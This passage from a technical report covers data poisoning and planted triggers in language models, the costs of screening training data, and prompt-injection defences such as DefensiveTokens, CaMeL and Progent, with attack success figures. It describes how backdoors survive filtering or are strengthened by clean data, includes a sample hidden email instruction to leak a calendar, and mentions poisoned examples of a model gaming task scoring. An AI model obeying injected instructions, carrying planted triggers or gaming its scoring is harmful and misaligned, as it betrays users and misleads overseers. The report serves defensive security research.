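Δ_P = C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Overall quality therefore depends on the share of poison, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

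The theorem's limit shrinks as honest users are added, so for a fixed number of attackers, more clean data makes it less restrictive. But Souly and colleagues found that a planted trigger worked just as well when clean data was added. Both results can hold because the theorem limits the error of an average, and a model can contain a trigger even when that average is almost perfect. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the main danger of planted triggers, which is behavior like that of Hu and colleagues' agents, normal on nearly every input and dangerous on a few.

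Collecting more training data can still reduce security for a simpler reason than the one in the proof, because a larger collection can include more poisoned pages. If one web page in ten million carries the same planted trigger, a collection of ten million pages contains about one, which is probably harmless. A collection of 2.5 billion contains about 250, which is enough for the attack to work even though each page is no more effective. If the attacker has planted only 100 pages, collecting more text cannot bring in more than 100.

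The impossibility result also depends on its assumptions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that secure learning is possible when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind, though they consider this unrealistic for language. The theorem also covers the worst case, in which nothing distinguishes malicious text from honest text. That case no longer applies if a developer can verify where some of the text came from or recognise some of the poison. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying the people and organisations that supply data, which would leave developers with somewhat less text but let them know whom it came from.

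## Screening training data and what it costs in volume

A developer who trains on text from strangers can accept everything, screen it for poisoned documents, or use only trusted sources. Accepting everything keeps all the poison, while using only trusted sources removes most of the text. Screening is a compromise, and its value depends on how many poisoned documents it misses, because whether a planted trigger works seems to depend more on their number than on their share of the data.

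### The available screens

Developers already filter their data, but mostly for other reasons. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates and near-duplicates so that the model would memorise less, and automatically filtered out sexual content and personal data.

General filters also remove some poison by accident. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. Language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, which gives the overall survival rate of 5.5%. But Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that two standard filtering pipelines keep only 13% and 2.1% of Common Crawl. General filters therefore probably discard poisoned pages about as often as any others, so a developer who collects more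 pages to replace the lost volume will probably collect more poisoned ones too.

Four screens can target poison more directly. The one that takes the least work is a source list, which accepts or rejects a document by its web address. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. A source list will miss a poisoned comment on a trusted site.

Duplicate removal finds matching documents by the short runs of words they share and keeps one copy. It should stop an attacker who posts the same page 250 times. However, *MiST* (2026), which describes training data for a cybersecurity model, warns that this matching misses heavily paraphrased or translated copies. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, removing duplicates did not change how many planted comments survived.

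A classifier can filter documents by topic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used one to remove text about dangerous biology. The filter kept all documents containing fewer than two terms from a keyword list, roughly 91% of the total, and ran the classifier only on the rest. Filtering took 0.83% of the computation needed to train the paper's 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour and 1,000 tokens per document, that is about $16 per million documents.

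Screening for poison would take more computation, because nobody knows which keywords to list. If the classifier had to read every document, it would use about 10% of the computation needed to train a model of that size. The share is smaller for larger models, because training them takes more computation per token while the classifier's computation per token stays the same. For a model 100 times as large, the share would be about 0.1%.

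Embedding search flags documents that resemble known poisoned ones. Running an encoder with 110 million parameters takes roughly 0.5% of the computation needed to train O'Brien and colleagues' model on the same text, or about 1.2% with heavily overlapping chunks. The search also needs a good collection of known examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers share filters for harmful content, since none of them benefits from having that content. The same reasoning applies to sharing examples of known poisoned documents.

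| Screen | Cost per document | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | One lookup | Poison on trusted sites |
| Duplicate removal | A little ordinary processor time | Reworded and translated copies |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 0.83% of training computation | Poison without the listed words |
| Classifier on every document | About 10% of training computation | Poison unlike its training examples |
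| Embedding search | About 0.5% to 1.2% of training computation | Poison unlike the stored examples |

The percentages are for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the last two are estimates.

### How much poison a screen leaves

If a collection of a billion documents includes 1,000 poisoned ones, a screen with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would miss 100 of them and discard about ten million clean documents. If the attacker planted 5,000 instead, the screen would miss 500.

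In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger and 100 were not. By that measure, the screen would stop the smaller attack but not the larger one. With recall r and P planted documents, the number left is

(1 − r)P

A screen needs 98% recall to leave no more than 100 of 5,000 planted documents in the training data, and 99.8% if there are 50,000. Hu and colleagues also conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. A screen with 90% recall still makes the attacker plant ten times as many documents to get the same number through, but automated posting makes that fairly easy.

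Restricting the sources removes more poison but also discards much more data. Suppose trusted sources supply a tenth of the documents, and each of these is a tenth as likely to be poisoned.

| Choice | Poison left if 1,000 planted | Poison left if 5,000 planted | Clean documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Screen everything | 100 | 500 | 10 million |
| Use only trusted sources | 10 | 50 | 900 million |
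| Use trusted sources and screen them | 1 | 5 | 901 million |

People could not check the discarded documents by hand, because only about one in 11,000 would be poisoned. The 90% recall is an average over many kinds of poison. One attacker's documents may resemble one another, so the screen could catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

### What filtering does to a model's abilities

Losing 1% of the documents would probably do little harm. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. But they trained every model on the same 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered text to make up the difference, so their result shows that the model could do without those particular documents and is weaker evidence about training on less text.

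Removing only part of a document can reduce the damage further. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens preserved more of the models' ability in biology. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens made medical text as hard to learn as if training had used 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for removing documents. Scores on the subjects they wanted to keep did not noticeably fall. A screen for poisoned data could similarly cut a suspicious comment and keep the article above it, though Rathi and Radford did not test this.

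Filtering out a whole topic reduces the abilities that depend on it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

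Moonshot intended this loss, but a developer screening for poisoned data might cause a similar one by accident, since detectors often mistake harmless security text for attacks. The drop was also modest. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security data from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Much of the skill evidently came from other sources, such as general coding ability or the earlier training of Kimi K3.

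In other cases, filtering improved the model. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes training versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Models trained on text chosen by a quality filter did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning. Training on a strictly filtered set of about 1.15 million examples gave an average score of 68.8 on six benchmarks, compared with 68.0 for a looser set of 1.83 million. However, the score on a set of maths problems fell from 77.6 to 75.4.

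Mohri and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained models on samples of Common Crawl, with and without standard filters, repeating the same text many times. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with no filter. Large models also tolerated added junk text well, and even improved with extra documents whose words were in random order.

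Whether filtering helps depends mainly on how much computation the developer has. Choosing the better text helps when there is more than the developer can train on, but discarding text loses information when the developer can train on all of it several times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat one standard filter at about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training runs they cite, so quality filtering is still worthwhile for now.

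These results don't justify tolerating poisoned data. The junk data contained no planted trigger, and the experiments measured how well models predicted ordinary text, which a trigger hardly affects.

A developer can also label low-quality text instead of discarding it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that keeping such text with a tag marking its quality worked better than removing it, and that the advantage grew with more computation. Labeling preserves the volume of training data, but it also leaves any poisoned text in it.

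A sensible compromise is to screen fine-tuning data strictly, since less text can produce a better model there, and to screen pretraining data while keeping most of it.

### Poison that looks harmless

Screening works best when the unwanted text has a recognisable subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. A planted trigger produces a very narrow behaviour. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says the main difficulty is labelling data accurately at scale, and that filtering fails when a developer finds only half of the harmful examples.

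Poisoned training data can look normal, which leaves little for a filter to detect. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, and one of their triggers was a normal file path. Embeddings may not help either. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) tested poison for models that handle both images and text, using a common word as the trigger. The embedding distances of clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) also showed that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

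### When clean data strengthens poison

Adding more clean data may not neutralize poison that screening misses. Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference to a planted trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that clean data can even make such a trigger work.

In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 examples contained numbers but no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these examples alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the normal model had written for users with other names or none. The copy trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

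Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as the full mixture, produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. In one, outdated bird names led models to write like someone from the 19th century. In another, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the scoring of simple tasks, under a system prompt instruction to care only about passing. The researchers then measured how often the model answered unrelated questions in misaligned ways, meaning ways its developers would not want. They also trained a small image classifier to label digits with a white patch as 7, then tested it on new digits with the patch.

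| Experiment | Trigger | Unwanted behaviour, poison only | Unwanted behaviour, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4B | The name Michael | 0% | 98.7% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gamed tasks, Qwen3-8B | System prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Image classifier | White patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

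In the gamed-task experiment, every training set had 970 examples. The rate was 4.3% before any fine-tuning and 15.7% after training on a mixture that was one-fifth poisoned. This mixture had a stronger effect with far fewer poisoned examples.

This is probably because clean data removes an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can link German to either one. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model but has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without German, so the name becomes the better predictor of German.

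Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary questions:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give

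L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03

Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76

If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The model never answered in German when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, and removing the names from every example also eliminated the effect. However, the formula does not explain why 50,000 or more poisoned examples could teach Gemma the behaviour without any clean data.

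Clean data does not always strengthen poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples nearly eliminated a similar hidden trait. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that one attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, based on the finding that 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as twice as many of each. That finding could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough.

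The dilution study tested only fine-tuning, using small models and poison the researchers built themselves. The effect also weakened when training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Web-scale pretraining would usually be well below that level, so the result is most relevant to fine-tuning. Even in fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, so a screen that removes enough of the poisoned ones should still help.

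Developers should test the complete mixture. If they fine-tune a small model on a suspicious batch alone, they may see nothing wrong, then create a working trigger by adding clean examples of the same kind. The tests should also include the names, templates and system prompts that distinguish one source from another. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising these features before mixing data, but have not tested this. Quality tags could cause the same problem if most of the poisoned text carries one tag and similar clean text carries another.

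### What to record during training

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured success. Outsiders cannot judge such a filter, and without good records the developer may not be able to either. A later audit would need:

- the web address, download date and digital fingerprint of every document, since the page may change or disappear
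- the version, threshold and score of every screen, with copies of rejected documents so that auditors can measure false positives
- the text sample used to build the vocabulary and each token's count in the final data, which reveal glitch tokens created by late filtering
- the exact mixture at each stage and the order in which documents entered training
- regular checkpoints, along with the optimizer state, the running values that training needs to continue exactly where it stopped

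At 200 bytes each, a billion document records take up 200 gigabytes, not counting the text itself. Several checkpoints take more space. One checkpoint of a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 156 gigabytes at 12 bytes per parameter, so a developer might keep only some of them.

Souly and colleagues could restart Pythia's training from the halfway point and add poisoned data under controlled conditions because its developers had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states. An auditor could also use checkpoints to replay part of a model's training without a group of suspicious documents and see whether a behaviour disappears.

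If someone discovers a trigger after release, the developer can search the stored training text for it, find where the documents came from and check what else those sources supplied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also suggests tracing risky behaviours to particular training examples to build safer datasets. The dilution study complicates such tracing. Poisoned examples may have no effect without the clean ones, so the auditor needs the whole mixture.

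## Hardening the model and limiting what an injection can do

Some injections will get past any input filter. Developers can train the model to ignore them, which makes an attack less likely to work. They can also restrict the surrounding software so that a model that follows an injection can do little damage.

### Training a model to rank instructions

A model can learn to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any text from emails, web pages and tools. The model trains on examples in which instructions conflict and the correct answer follows the higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward it, the model should write the summary without forwarding the email. Wallace and colleagues formalised this method in 2024, and OpenAI and Google have used it in models such as GPT-4o and Gemini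 2.5 Flash.

Two related methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to ignore any instruction in the part of the prompt reserved for data. StruQ adds injections to half the training examples but leaves the target answers unchanged. SecAlign also penalises the answer the injection asks for.

None of these methods guarantees protection. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, existing attacks on GPT-4o-mini, which is trained to rank instructions, succeeded 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on a second. On the second benchmark, attacks optimised against StruQ succeeded almost every time, and those optimised against SecAlign succeeded 88% of the time.

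### DefensiveTokens

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a similar effect without changing the model's weights. The method adds five new tokens to the vocabulary and optimises only their embeddings. The software places these tokens before the rest of the input when a task involves untrusted text, and leaves them out otherwise.

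Let t be the five embeddings, x a training prompt and y the answer the original model gave before anyone added an injection. Training adjusts t to minimise

L = −log p(y | t, x)

where p is the probability that the model gives the answer y. Half the prompts contain an injection, so t has to steer the model towards the answer it would have given without one. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, training adjusts only 20,480 values, which took an hour on four Nvidia A100 processors.

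The table shows the share of test samples on which the attack succeeded, averaged over four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last column is for StruQ with all the model's weights retrained.

| Test | No defence | DefensiveTokens | StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, handwritten attacks | 74.6% | 1.7% | 0% |
| SEP | 79.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| TaskTracker | 27.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 26.6% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
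| AlpacaFarm, optimised attacks | 95.2% | 48.8% | 28.8% |

DefensiveTokens were nearly as effective as retraining against handwritten attacks, but failed about half the time against an attacker who had the model's weights and the new embeddings. They were still far better than a written reminder to ignore instructions in the data. The reminder raised attack success on InjecAgent to 33.3%. DefensiveTokens hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers.

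The position of the tokens strongly affects the quality of the model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B's answers beat those of a reference model 28.5% of the time with five tokens at the start of the input, and 5.1% of the time with five tokens optimised for the end. The tokens' embeddings are more than 100 times as large as those of ordinary tokens, measured by the sum of their absolute values, so a normal word is unlikely to have the same effect. A vocabulary audit that looks for extreme norms would flag these tokens, but the auditor should leave them alone.

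Only someone with access to the weights can create DefensiveTokens, so customers of a closed model depend on its provider to supply them. The tokens also don't protect against a malicious user, because their training treats the user's instructions as trustworthy.

### Injection figures in system cards

AI companies report some attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The success rate for a single attempt can be much lower than the rate over repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

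If the attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, ten would have been enough to reach 86%. Attacks must therefore have failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others.

The Decoder reports results for Claude Opus 5 from a test by the security firm Gray Swan and from Anthropic's browser agent. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, and *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026) covers the larger GPT-6 model. The table converts robustness scores into attack success rates.

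| Model and test | Attack success | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% | Per scenario, within 15 attempts |
| Opus 5, browser agent | 0% | Per scenario, 129 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct injection | 0.01% | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | 2.87% | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection | 8.5% | Per scenario, number of attempts unclear |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ. For example, ctsd gives a rate of 4.8% for indirect injections against Opus 5, more than twice the Gray Swan figure. Comparing successive models from the same company is more informative. Gray Swan's rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

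Newer models are already available. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A defender should check the system card for the exact version they run and look for an attack success rate measured over many attempts on tasks similar to their own.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

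*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. One way is to divide the work between two models, so that a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text and a privileged model, which never sees that text, has the tools.

The strictest version lets nothing pass from the first model to the second, which rules out any task where the text should influence the action. The type-directed version by Jacob and colleagues lets through only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. Lists of these values must be short, because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence letter by letter.

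Suppose a user asks an email assistant to arrange a meeting with Lena, a supplier. Lena's reply offers Tuesday at 14:00 or Thursday at 10:00 and contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to send her the user's calendar.

1. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the two times. Each has to be one of 63 allowed values, for nine one-hour slots on each of seven days.
2. The software rejects any value that is not on the list.
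3. The privileged model receives only the two times, compares them with the calendar and chooses Thursday.
4. A separate model writes the confirmation. It receives the chosen time but not the calendar or Lena's email.

If the hidden text takes over the quarantined model, it can at worst make the model return the wrong times, because none of the 63 values means "send the calendar".

Jacob and colleagues tested a similar assistant on 100 pairs of simulated people, using GPT-4o. When the other person attacked it, the undefended version leaked private calendar details in 63% of email threads, while the protected version never leaked any. Without attacks, the two versions arranged 90% and 91% of meetings correctly.

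Their design may have a weak point. The quarantined model can also pass on a description of the meeting, which the software copies into the calendar without showing it to the privileged model. But the privileged model reads the calendar in later tasks, so an injection in the description could reach it. The software should hide the description from that model or keep treating it as untrusted.

Other requests are harder to fit into restricted values.

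| Request to the assistant | What the privileged model needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Find a time that suits Lena" | Choices from a list of times | Possible |
| "Flag invoices above £500" | A number | Possible, but the sender can lie about the amount |
| "Summarise this thread for me" | Nothing, since the summary goes straight to the user | Possible, but the summary may mislead |
| "Answer Lena's questions and send the reply" | The questions in her own words | Impossible without the user checking and sending a draft |
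| "Do whatever the attached checklist says" | The instructions themselves | Impossible |

Restricting what the quarantined model can pass on reduces performance most when the task depends on wording. In a test on software bugs, the model could pass on only the type of bug, its likely location and similar details. Attack success fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Finding a suitable set of values for this task took considerable testing.

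### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted data without letting that data change the task's steps. A privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before every tool call. If the user asks the assistant to send a quote to the address in Lena's email, an injection in that email might change the address, but it cannot add a second message. A rule can require the user's approval before the quote goes to an address taken from an email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No injection succeeded under the evaluation's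 assumptions about the attacker. However, Debenedetti and colleagues showed that information can leak indirectly, for example through an error that occurs only when private data has a certain value.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent, because it can run as a separate layer that checks every tool call. A language model writes rules for the user's task, such as "send email only to Lena", and ordinary code enforces them. In the Progent paper's tests, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark for agents. But Progent checks a tool call's name and arguments without tracking where their content came from, so an injection could still cause the agent to send private information to an approved recipient. The model that writes the rules may also revise them after reading tool results, which gives an attacker a way to influence the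 rules.

### Filtering the output for known secrets

An output filter checks the model's reply before anyone receives it. In the April 2026 test by Deep and colleagues, ordinary code blocked any reply that contained text from the chatbot's system prompt, which held three secrets. They ran this filter three times alone and three times with all their other defences, with 5,000 attacks per run. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would total 30,000.

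The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact text. A reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could have passed the filter and still counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check for meaning. Blocking replies can also reveal a secret, because an attacker who gets the chatbot to repeat a guess at a four-digit code can tell whether the guess was right by whether the reply is blocked.

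Even so, a known secret is much easier to protect than an agent's actions, because the software can check replies for the exact string, which rarely has a good reason to appear there. Harmful emails and payments have no fixed string to check for. An instruction to "send £400 to this account" may come from the user or an attacker, so the software has to determine who chose the amount and the account. The safest way to protect secrets is to keep them out of the prompt and let a separate service use them when the agent calls a tool.

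### Testing controls outside the model

CaMeL, Progent and similar systems got their best-known results against fixed attacks, as did many detectors that later failed. In June 2026, researchers at the security company LaunchSafe proposed a tougher testing protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The attacker knows the defence's rules and may optimise text against them, fake the source of a value, trick the user into approving an action or look for indirect leaks. The tester measures harmful actions, completed tasks, requests for approval and added computation.

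LaunchSafe then carried out a small part of this protocol. It ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule writer, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications. Its adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, approved step so that the rule-writing model would allow it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
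|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%, 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3%, 28.5% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one (2.6% against 4.2%). LaunchSafe suggests that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. Banking was the exception, with a rise of 1.8 points. LaunchSafe describes this rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3). With only three runs, it could still be chance.

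With Progent, the agent completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The drop in completed tasks may account for some of the drop in successful attacks. The email results don't show whether Progent improves security, because the agent ignored every injection even without it.

LaunchSafe did not test CaMeL, stronger agents, attacks optimised with access to the weights, or attacks on users who approve actions. The most important gap is attacks that use only permitted actions. For example, if an assistant is allowed to reply to Lena, an injection could make it mention the highest price the user would pay, and no rule about recipients would stop it.

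### A complete design for an email assistant

The meeting assistant can combine these controls with the earlier ones. The table lists the pre-launch checks first, then the controls in the order Lena's email reaches them.

| Step | Control | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before launch, screen the training data, audit the vocabulary and repair glitch tokens | Planted triggers and strings that the model misreads |
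| 2 | Remove hidden characters and encode the email separately from the chat template | Invisible instructions and forged system messages |
| 3 | Run an embedding search and a trained detector on short chunks; an alarm suspends sending | Copied and reworded injections |
| 4 | Let a quarantined model with DefensiveTokens read the email and return only allowed times | New injections that the detector misses |
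| 5 | Plan with a privileged model trained to rank instructions | Untrusted text that arrives by an overlooked route, such as a calendar entry |
| 6 | Allow only replies within the thread and bookings in free slots | A privileged model that follows an injection anyway |
| 7 | Ask the user before adding a recipient or attachment | Unusual actions that fixed rules cannot judge |
| 8 | Give the model that writes the reply only the chosen time | Private facts leaked in an otherwise permitted email |
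| 9 | Search the outgoing email for known secrets | Passwords or keys that reach the reply through a software error |
| 10 | Log every alarm and refusal, and limit attempts per sender | Attackers who keep trying |

A developer using a closed model has to rely on the provider for the first step and for DefensiveTokens, but can build most of the rest. If resources are limited, steps 4, 6 and 8 should come first, because they limit the damage even when nobody recognises the attack.

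The developer should not multiply the controls' failure rates to estimate the overall risk. If the detector misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 2%, the combined rate is 0.2% only if the two failures are independent, and an adapting attacker looks for text that causes both. Testing the whole system, then testing it again with the detector off, is better. If the detector is always on, it may stop the test attacks before they reach the later controls, and a mistake in the sending rules could go unnoticed.
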